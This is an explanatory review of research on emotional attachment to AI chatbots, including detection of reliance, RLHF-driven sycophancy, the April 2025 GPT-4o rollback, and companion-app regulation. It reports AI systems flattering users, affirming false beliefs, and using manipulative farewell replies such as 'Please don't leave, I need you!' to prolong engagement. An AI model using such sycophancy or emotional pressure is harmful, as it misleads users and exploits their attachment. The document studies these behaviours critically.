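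Loneliness is a reasonable predictor of who seeks out a chatbot for company, but not of who bonds most closely with one. Loneliness may matter more when a chatbot disappears, because someone with few friends loses a larger share of their support, but this idea is plausible rather than tested. The studies of Replika, ChatGPT and Soulmate relied on Reddit posts and accounts users wrote afterwards, and did not measure how lonely those users had been.

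### Adolescence and acute distress

OpenAI gives teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT, but there is little direct evidence that they bond with chatbots more strongly than adults do. Nguyen, Wang, Sahandi and their colleagues all studied adults, as did Kirk and colleagues in their month-long trial. The best-known evidence of harm to teenagers comes from individual cases. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. Such a case shows how serious the outcome may be, but not whether teenagers face a higher risk than adults. The argument for protecting them rests more on general reasons, such as their limited experience of relationships and the law's treatment of minors.

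Acute distress has a clearer theoretical basis as a risk factor, because stress activates the attachment system. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina concluded that distressed and isolated Replika users could form attachment bonds if the app gave them emotional support and a sense of security. Distress also makes harm more likely whether or not the user has formed a bond, since a careless reply to someone thinking about suicide can be dangerous even in a first conversation.

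Unlike attachment style, distress can come and go within hours. The woman who failed her driving test might be miserable on Tuesday evening and fine by Thursday. A system that labelled her at risk on Tuesday would need some way to remove the label.

### What conversations reveal

A company could survey its users about loneliness or attachment, but few would answer. Users' messages may provide some of the same information. Wang and colleagues analysed 19,930 short messages from participants who had shared their ChatGPT histories, and counted words of different types. More anxious participants used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28). Avoidance had no reliable link with any type of word.

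In a sample of these messages from the most anxious users, 74% asked for homework help, technical help or information, and only 13% expressed something personal. The way people phrase ordinary requests may therefore reveal something about how they relate to partners. Wang and colleagues see this as a privacy risk that existing safeguards don't address. Habits of phrasing run through everything users write, so they are harder to remove than a name or address.

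A correlation of 0.31 is too weak to classify individuals. If a company picked out the half of its users who wrote most emotionally, about 60% of them would belong to the more anxious half, assuming both traits follow a bell curve, compared with 50% in a random pick. But a language model could combine many clues, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which such models inferred psychological traits from short texts more accurately than human judges.

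A company could use the same inference to protect people or exploit them. It might make a chatbot more careful with an anxious user or, in Wang and colleagues' example, show a paywall just when that user seems to need reassurance.

### Detecting reliance in conversations

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise their 14 behaviours. Three to five people had read each conversation and labelled the user's messages. The researchers then asked three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, whether a message showed a particular behaviour, and included up to five messages on either side as context. They ran the models on their own computers so that no private conversation went to an outside company.

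They scored each detector with a measure called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and recall is the share of messages showing the behaviour that the detector flags. If P is precision and R is recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure. Nguyen and colleagues counted a detector as satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 and performed well on messages without the behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector passed. Scores ranged from 0.70 for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion to 1.00 for saying that it made the user feel less alone. Claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs scored 0.96.

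These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers tried many combinations of models and prompts and reported the best one for each behaviour, using the same conversations to choose it and to score it. Some behaviours also came from very few people. Feeling less alone appeared in only four conversation histories, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would work on other users. The detectors missed every example of two behaviours, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning to the chatbot compulsively. These sound like two of the most worrying behaviours, but the researchers had only six examples of them in total.

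The detectors also detect reliance, not harm. People identified the harms by hand, and some harm categories overlapped with the behaviours. For example, the harm that most often accompanied the behaviour "emotional dependence" was "dependency".

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should look for. Sharing details of one's private life made up over a third of the behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues recorded. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, instructs its classifier not to count even deeply personal disclosure as attachment unless the user also shows emotional dependence or talks about the relationship. A user who calmly describes a divorce would therefore count under Nguyen and colleagues' scheme but not under this one.

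Systems may need to look for risk in patterns across many messages rather than in single messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that five of the conversation histories contained 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance, and they recommend watching for patterns that recur and build on each other. The dependency profile in Kirk and colleagues' trial was also a pattern over time, and finding it took a month of repeated questionnaires. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is trying to identify when a relationship with a chatbot starts to become harmful. The team is studying court documents and simulated conversations, partly because real conversations are private, and a working detection method remains a long-term aim. OpenAI is also working on risks that become clear only over many messages, but has so far limited this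 work to self-harm and harm to others.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age is the one marker that a major general assistant already estimates. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the topics people discuss, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the age the user has given. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that, since August 2026, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 has been placed in the teenage version by default. An adult placed there by mistake can confirm their age through the identity-checking company Persona, using a live selfie or an official document.

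The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode* reports that it classified about 12% of minors as adults in early tests, citing insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom saw the age check as an invasion of privacy.

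The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found a more basic failure in an October 2026 test. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but no account switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers were only posing as teenagers, so their accounts may have lacked other signs that the system uses, but ignoring a stated age of 13 is still hard to defend.

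The institute also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a teenager is in danger. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes one test in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. If alerts depend on a long history, they will miss a crisis that starts suddenly.

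### Why most flags for a rare trait are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users (1,500 in every million) and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the trait, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of those who don't. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 attached users. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. In general, if p is the share of users with the trait,

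share of flags that are right = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Being under 18 is much more common. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that roughly 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. The service now has over a billion weekly users, so about one in ten is a minor. In the table, the detector is equally accurate for both traits.

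| Per 1,000,000 users | Heightened attachment | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the trait | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 90,000 |
| Missed | 150 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 91% |

The detector wrongly flags about the same number of people for age as for attachment. It correctly flags ten times as many people for age, so the correct flags outnumber the mistakes. For attachment, the mistakes outnumber the correct flags by more than seven to one.

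No published detector of attachment is as accurate on ordinary users as assumed here. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on sets of messages in which one in five showed the behaviour. In the full conversations, only about one user message in 800 contained a claim that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, so precision would be far lower in real use than in the tests.

A company could reduce false alarms by using a stricter detector or by running a second check on everyone flagged. With a specificity of 99.9% and the same sensitivity, about 57% of the stricter detector's flags would be correct. If the second check were as accurate as the original detector and made unrelated mistakes, 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would find only 81% of attached users. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example,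 both could flag a novelist who is drafting love letters to a robot.

The base rate also depends on the product. Nguyen and colleagues found visible harm in about one in ten conversation histories from companion apps, so a harm detector might give far fewer false alarms on Replika than on ChatGPT. However, the histories came from volunteers, who may not resemble other users.

Errors about attachment are also harder to correct than errors about age. An adult can prove their age with a passport, but no document shows that someone isn't too attached to a chatbot. Asking the user may not settle the question either, because someone who was wrongly flagged and someone who doesn't recognise their dependence would both say they are fine.

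## Approval training and appeals to the user's sympathy

Some chatbot behaviors that strengthen users' attachment do little to help them. Developers train models on people's approval, which can reward warmth and agreement even when a different reply would serve the user better. Some companion apps also respond with a plea to stay when a user says goodbye.

### How ratings shape a model

Most chatbots go through a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this stage can make a model more sycophantic. First, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the usual formula is

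P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of a reply after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a warm reply or a plain one, and 60% of raters prefer the warm one. The warm reply then scores about 0.41 higher. If β is 1, the trained model gives the warm reply 60% of the time, but if β is 5, it gives it 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model.

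Approval training can teach a model either to agree with users' mistakes or to correct them, depending on which replies raters reward. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made the chatbot agree more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

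### Do raters prefer agreement?

Raters favour agreement less than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. For each, it subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right, so much of this preference was reasonable.

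When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a model learns about agreement therefore depends on who rates its replies and what they think they are judging.

Training on ratings from language models, as well as from humans, can make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using language-model judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model wrongly agreed with users about 3 points more often than models whose judges played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised wrongful agreement by 7 points. A chatbot that has more information about a user may therefore be less likely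 to correct them.

Some of the tendency is present before any of this training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards an answer the user suggested. They mostly kept their own answer when a user simply objected to it, but every version with further training gave way more often. Some of these versions had been further trained only on example conversations, so approval training can't be the only cause.

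### What a single rating misses

A rater sees one reply, perhaps with the conversation that led to it. The score can't reflect how the user will feel three weeks later, so it would not capture effects such as the sadness at parting that grew over the month in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Measuring for longer would help only if the developer measured the right thing. A company that counted return visits would record a user's growing dependence as a success.

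An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how training on users' approval can go wrong. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also describes testing new models on a small group of users and comparing their ratings and patterns of use. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI withdrew the update. Its early assessment was that several changes made at once had combined to cause the problem, so the reward based on the buttons may not have been the only cause.

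### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also changes the content of its replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with the original model.

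The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for questions with nothing added was 7.4.

The researchers also added remarks of the kind that people make when they confide in someone.

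| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a false belief. One example of their mistakes appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). A warm model might respond to a user who asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina by suggesting that they "dive into this intriguing piece of history together".

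This matters for attachment because people looking for comfort often express sadness and a doubtful belief in the same message. The woman who failed her driving test might write that she feels hopeless and is sure the examiner fails young women on purpose. If the chatbot agrees, she may feel understood, but she won't find out what to practise.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and test condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the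 originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

One weakness is that the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth. Training a model to validate people could make it validate their mistakes, even if a friendly tone alone would not. But this can't easily explain the extra errors on questions where the user expressed no opinion.

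### A rebuttal

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations themselves caused much of the decline. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations and three small models, and added a version trained on the replies in their original tone. That version often declined at least as much as the warm one. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama lost 9 points with either kind of training. On trivia, a DeepSeek model lost 14 points with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones, although Llama and Qwen lost more with the warm ones.

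Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy can't settle the matter. Even before training, the three models resisted the user's view on only about 4% to 6% of the questions, so they had little room to get worse.

The researchers' other results suggest that warmth does have drawbacks. When they trained the models on examples that matched the tests more closely, warmth left most scores nearly unchanged. But honesty, measured by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, fell by 23 points in Llama, 13 in DeepSeek and 9 in Qwen. All three were more honest when the researchers matched the tone to the task, using warmth for emotional support and firmness for mistaken claims. In a preliminary run with one model, directly rewarding empathy also reduced honesty and factual recall.

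Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, which may lose abilities easily when trained on unsuitable data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on much larger models. If the conversations alone had caused the errors, the cold versions should have made them too. Nobody has yet trained those larger models on the original replies, which would be the most direct test.

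Warmth need not make a model worse. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general warmth training made models less safe, but a different training method made them both warmer and safer. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that developers who train for warmth without also rewarding accuracy are likely to get more agreement than they wanted.

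### The caregiving system

Companion apps can also strengthen a bond by seeming to need the user. Attachment theory describes a caregiving system that complements the one that makes infants seek protection. It moves people to comfort and protect someone who appears distressed or vulnerable, as when a parent gets up for a crying baby. The toddlers who put a blanket over the robot QRIO when its battery ran low may have been acting on a similar impulse.

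De Freitas argues that a companion app can engage both systems at once. Users who leave a companion that seems upset lose a source of comfort and may also feel that they are abandoning someone in need. De Freitas calls this a "double whammy" and suggests that it could draw people away from each other, because users may give a chatbot the care they would otherwise give to friends or family. Older people who have lost a partner or pet may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after. De Freitas also names adolescents, who are highly sensitive to social signals but have less control over their impulses.

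A 2018 experiment shows that such appeals can work. Aike Horstmann and colleagues in Germany had people complete tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then asked them to switch it off. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it.

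People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike beforehand, which the researchers had not expected. The robot's sudden display of fear may have confused people, so some of the delay could be due to surprise rather than sympathy.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to give an app a chance to respond before they leave.

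The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. Two people read each reply to the goodbye and judged whether it used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
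| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The audit covered six apps, but De Freitas's later paper describes it as an audit of five platforms, probably because only five used these tactics. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for those five, and including Flourish, the sixth app, would lower it to 31%. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of every conversation. The audit therefore shows how the apps treat a new user after a few messages, and long-term users may see these tactics more or less often.

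### What keeps people talking

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to send a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

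| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Extra seconds spent chatting | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
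| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

(Another 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye, and some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages, so even the most effective tactic added only three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. The participants also had no plans of their own to leave, since the experiment told them when to say goodbye.

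The most effective reply worked by making people curious. Others made people angry enough to write back, but the anger did not keep them in the conversation much longer. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any tactic. In a sample of participants who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. One told it, "You take care of yourself too".

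These results give the caregiving argument little support so far. The reply that appealed most directly to sympathy, "Please don't leave, I need you!", had the smallest effect, and guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. But people may feel little responsibility for a companion they met 15 minutes ago. Someone who has confided in one for a year could react very differently. A woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study, for example, felt guilty for not spending more time with her companion.

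De Freitas makes two predictions that could settle this, but nobody has tested either. The first is that pleas for care will keep people in a conversation longer once they are attached. To test it, researchers could have people talk to a companion for several weeks, give some of them a version designed to build a stronger bond, and then vary how the companion responds to a goodbye. The closest evidence is an experiment with 1,160 people, in which the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. But that reply appeals to curiosity, and 15 minutes is too short to form a bond.

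The second prediction is that feeling responsible for a chatbot, or guilty about leaving it, helps explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it. To test this prediction, researchers would have to measure these feelings separately from comfort, but most studies of companion apps measure only comfort.

### Resentment and revenue

Users resented some tactics much more than others. The plea and the grabbed arm made people considerably more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. After the chat experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the companion had been "clingy" or "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These people were reacting to an imaginary app or to a companion they had known only briefly, so their reactions may not show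 how attached users would respond.

The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and provoked no more resentment than an ordinary goodbye, although people rated it as more manipulative. Fear of a backlash therefore gives companies little reason to avoid it. Outside rules may have more influence on its use.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and they tend to earn more when people stay longer. Flourish, the one app that never used these tactics, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. It sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial pressure encourages manipulation, but a single exception can't prove it.

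The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues say the replies could come from developers' instructions or from the way the models were trained. A model trained to prolong conversations could learn to hint at unfinished business even if no developer wrote such a line. On some apps, the companion may also be playing a character that another user wrote as jealous or needy.

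When Wired asked the companies about the audit in 2025, Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks.

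## Ways to reduce attunement cues and the evidence for each

Developers can weaken the cues that encourage attachment by changing what a chatbot writes, what it stores about users, when people can use it and how it is withdrawn. Several governments now require some of these changes, mostly for users under 18.

Researchers have tested very few of these controls for their effect on attachment. The month-long trial of warm and cold models varied several warm behaviours together and varied memory separately. A three-week experiment varied how much a chatbot disclosed about itself. The case for every other control rests on theory, surveys or experiments that measured something else. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and listed features that recur in companion products, including memory, emotional mirroring and framing the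 chatbot as a friend or partner. They describe the effects of these features on users only as "hypothesized".

### One message answered at three settings

Suppose the woman who failed her driving test writes that she can't face telling her father and that only the chatbot understands her. The table gives three possible replies.

| Setting | Reply |
|---|---|
| High | "My heart sank when I read that. I've been thinking about you ever since you practised those roundabouts. I know what it's like to let someone down, but I'll always be here for you. Stay and tell me everything." |
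| Middle | "That sounds disheartening, and it makes sense that you're dreading the conversation. What do you think he'll say? If it would help to have someone with you, is there a friend or relative you could ask?" |
| Low | "You can take another test after ten working days. The examiner's report lists the mistakes to practise. You could text your father if that would be easier than telling him in person." |

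In the high reply, the assistant claims to have an emotion, a past and thoughts about her between conversations. It also recalls a personal detail, promises to be there forever and asks her to stay. In the middle reply, it does none of this, but still names her feeling, treats it as reasonable and directs her to another person. In the low reply, it addresses only her situation.

Making a chatbot less warm doesn't always weaken attachment. In the month-long trial, separation distress peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, so a developer who reduced an over-affectionate model's warmth from +1 to +0.5 might make users more attached. The typical 2025 model was below that peak, so making it less warm should reduce attachment. The middle reply in the table differs from the moderate dose, though, because the steered model could still claim to have feelings.

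### Claims to have feelings or a life

A developer can stop a chatbot from claiming that it feels sad, misses the user or once had a childhood. The rest of the reply can stay the same, so most users would lose little. But nobody has removed only these claims for long enough to see whether users become less attached.

The evidence is slightly better for cutting the chatbot's disclosures about its own supposed life. These disclosures led users in the three-week experiment to confide more, so cutting them should slow the mutual confiding that brings people closer. The experiment on stress suggests that cutting them may also make a validating reply somewhat less comforting.

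New York has adopted an unusually strict rule for chatbots that talk to minors. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, these chatbots may not suggest that they are human, are alive or experience human emotions. They also may not imply a personal relationship with the user or offer personal opinions, even if the user asks for them. The ban covers fictional characters too, so as written it would stop ChatGPT from playing Juliet for a 16-year-old or pretending to be a French waiter for language practice. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

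California's version, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is narrower. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special relationship. The law does not generally ban opinions or fictional characters. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes similar rules in those states against false claims to be human or sentient.

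These laws cover different chatbots. New York's applies to nearly any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general assistants. Companies must give the restricted version to anyone whose age they haven't checked, so some adults will get it too. China's rules, set out article by article in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), protect adults as well as children. But they exclude services such as work assistants and question-answering tools if these don't offer continuing emotional interaction. That exclusion could matter a great deal if people elsewhere resemble British adults, who mostly use general assistants when they turn to AI for company.

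### Emotional mirroring and validation

Reducing mirroring and validation means the chatbot no longer names the user's feeling, matches their tone or tells them their reaction makes sense. This would probably weaken attachment. In the month-long trial, warmth affected attachment mostly by making people feel understood. In the other study, the caring companion Jessie made people feel far more heard than a formal assistant did. Neither study removed validation while keeping everything else the same, so its share of the effect is unknown.

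Formality also has the clearest drawback of any of these controls. Jessie relieved loneliness much more than the formal assistant did, so a company that made its chatbot formal would take most of that relief away from all users, including those who would never have become dependent. Users would mainly lose immediate comfort, because a month of warmth did not improve people's wellbeing.

A developer can instead have the chatbot keep validating feelings and stop validating only doubtful beliefs. If the woman writes that the examiner fails young women on purpose, the chatbot can acknowledge that she feels unfairly treated without agreeing that she was. This should reduce sycophancy but might do little to reduce attachment, since she could still feel understood.

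Lawmakers have mostly targeted excessive attunement cues. California's SB 1119 covers praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". China forbids companies from catering to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors without defining either term.

New York also bans questions and comments about a minor's emotions "that go beyond a direct response to a user prompt". If the woman were 17, the chatbot could probably ask what she expects her father to say, because she raised the subject. If she had asked only when she could retake the test, it could not ask how she was feeling. The rule could also stop a chatbot from checking on a teenager whose homework essay contains a worrying passage.

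In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued on behalf of a technology industry association that the bill's vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. The association's members have a commercial interest in looser rules, but others share the concern. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company facing a fine for each violation may decide that only replies with few attunement cues are safe.

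### Memory of personal details

A chatbot without memory of earlier conversations can't bring up what a user told it last week. In the month-long trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes, but four weeks may be too short to judge, since someone who has talked to a companion for two years has far more shared history to lose.

New York and California both restrict chatbot memory for minors. In New York, a chatbot may not use personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. California's SB 1119 requires memory to be off by default and lets only a parent turn it on. However, companies may turn it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop memory from weakening their safety measures.

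Those controls suggest that preventing unsafe or inaccurate replies is a better reason to restrict memory than reducing attachment. A chatbot that recalls and builds on earlier conversations about self-harm, for example, might gradually depart from its safety rules. The Meta study found that personal information can also make a model more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

Losing memory can also make a chatbot less safe. A teenager might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask on Wednesday how many painkillers are in a packet. A chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation can recognize the question as a possible warning sign. SB 1119 exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's law has no such exception and specifically restricts the use of information about mental health. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, which might resolve this.

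### Time limits, notifications and goodbyes

Attachment theory gives some reason to expect that limiting access would weaken a bond, because people rely on figures who are available when needed. But it also predicts that unreliable availability makes anxious people cling harder. A limit users know about in advance may be less upsetting than an unexpected interruption. Nobody has tested either prediction on chatbot users. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, longer use was only correlated with dependence.

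SB 1119 sets the most detailed limits. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the app may not send push notifications. The daily limit covers all of a company's companion chatbots together, so a child can't get round it by switching characters, but could still move to another company's app. The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

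The main risk of a time limit is that it could cut someone off at a bad moment. SB 1119's section on time limits makes no exception for a child in distress, although the bill separately requires companies to refer children at risk of suicide to a crisis service.

Character.AI went further in November 2025 and ended open-ended chat for under-18s, after gradually reducing their daily limit over a few weeks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that some users described it as "absolute hell". The ban was intended to protect teenagers, but those who were already attached also lost a companion.

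Unprompted messages are easier to give up, because users who want to talk can open the app without them. A notification saying that a companion misses the user combines an anthropomorphic cue with an invitation to return. The evidence against such messages is still indirect, because no study has measured how turning them off affects attachment.

Companies can also stop their chatbots from pleading when someone says goodbye. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the laws that Oregon and Washington passed in March 2026 as a new generation that regulates both design and attempts to maximise engagement. Under Oregon's law, when a minor wants to end a conversation, a chatbot may not produce a message that "simulates emotional distress".

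Oregon's rule covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" but apparently not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". In the farewell experiment, the second reply kept people in the conversation about twice as long. China's rule is broader and seems to cover both replies. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. The experiment measured minutes of extra conversation, so it is unclear whether an easier exit also weakens users' attachment.

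OpenAI makes a more general promise about engagement in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it says it does not intend to optimise replies for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial.

### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Many laws rely on reminders, which are easy to add and don't change the rest of the conversation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was an early example. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports a stricter schedule in Washington. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires reminders and covers adults.

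| Law | Users covered | When the reminder must appear |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | Everyone | At the start and every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Minors | Every hour |
| China's rules | Everyone | Every two hours of continuous use, plus whenever a user shows signs of dependence |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Minors | Periodically during long conversations |

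(China's two-hour reminder is about the time spent. The one for dependent users says that the replies come from AI.)

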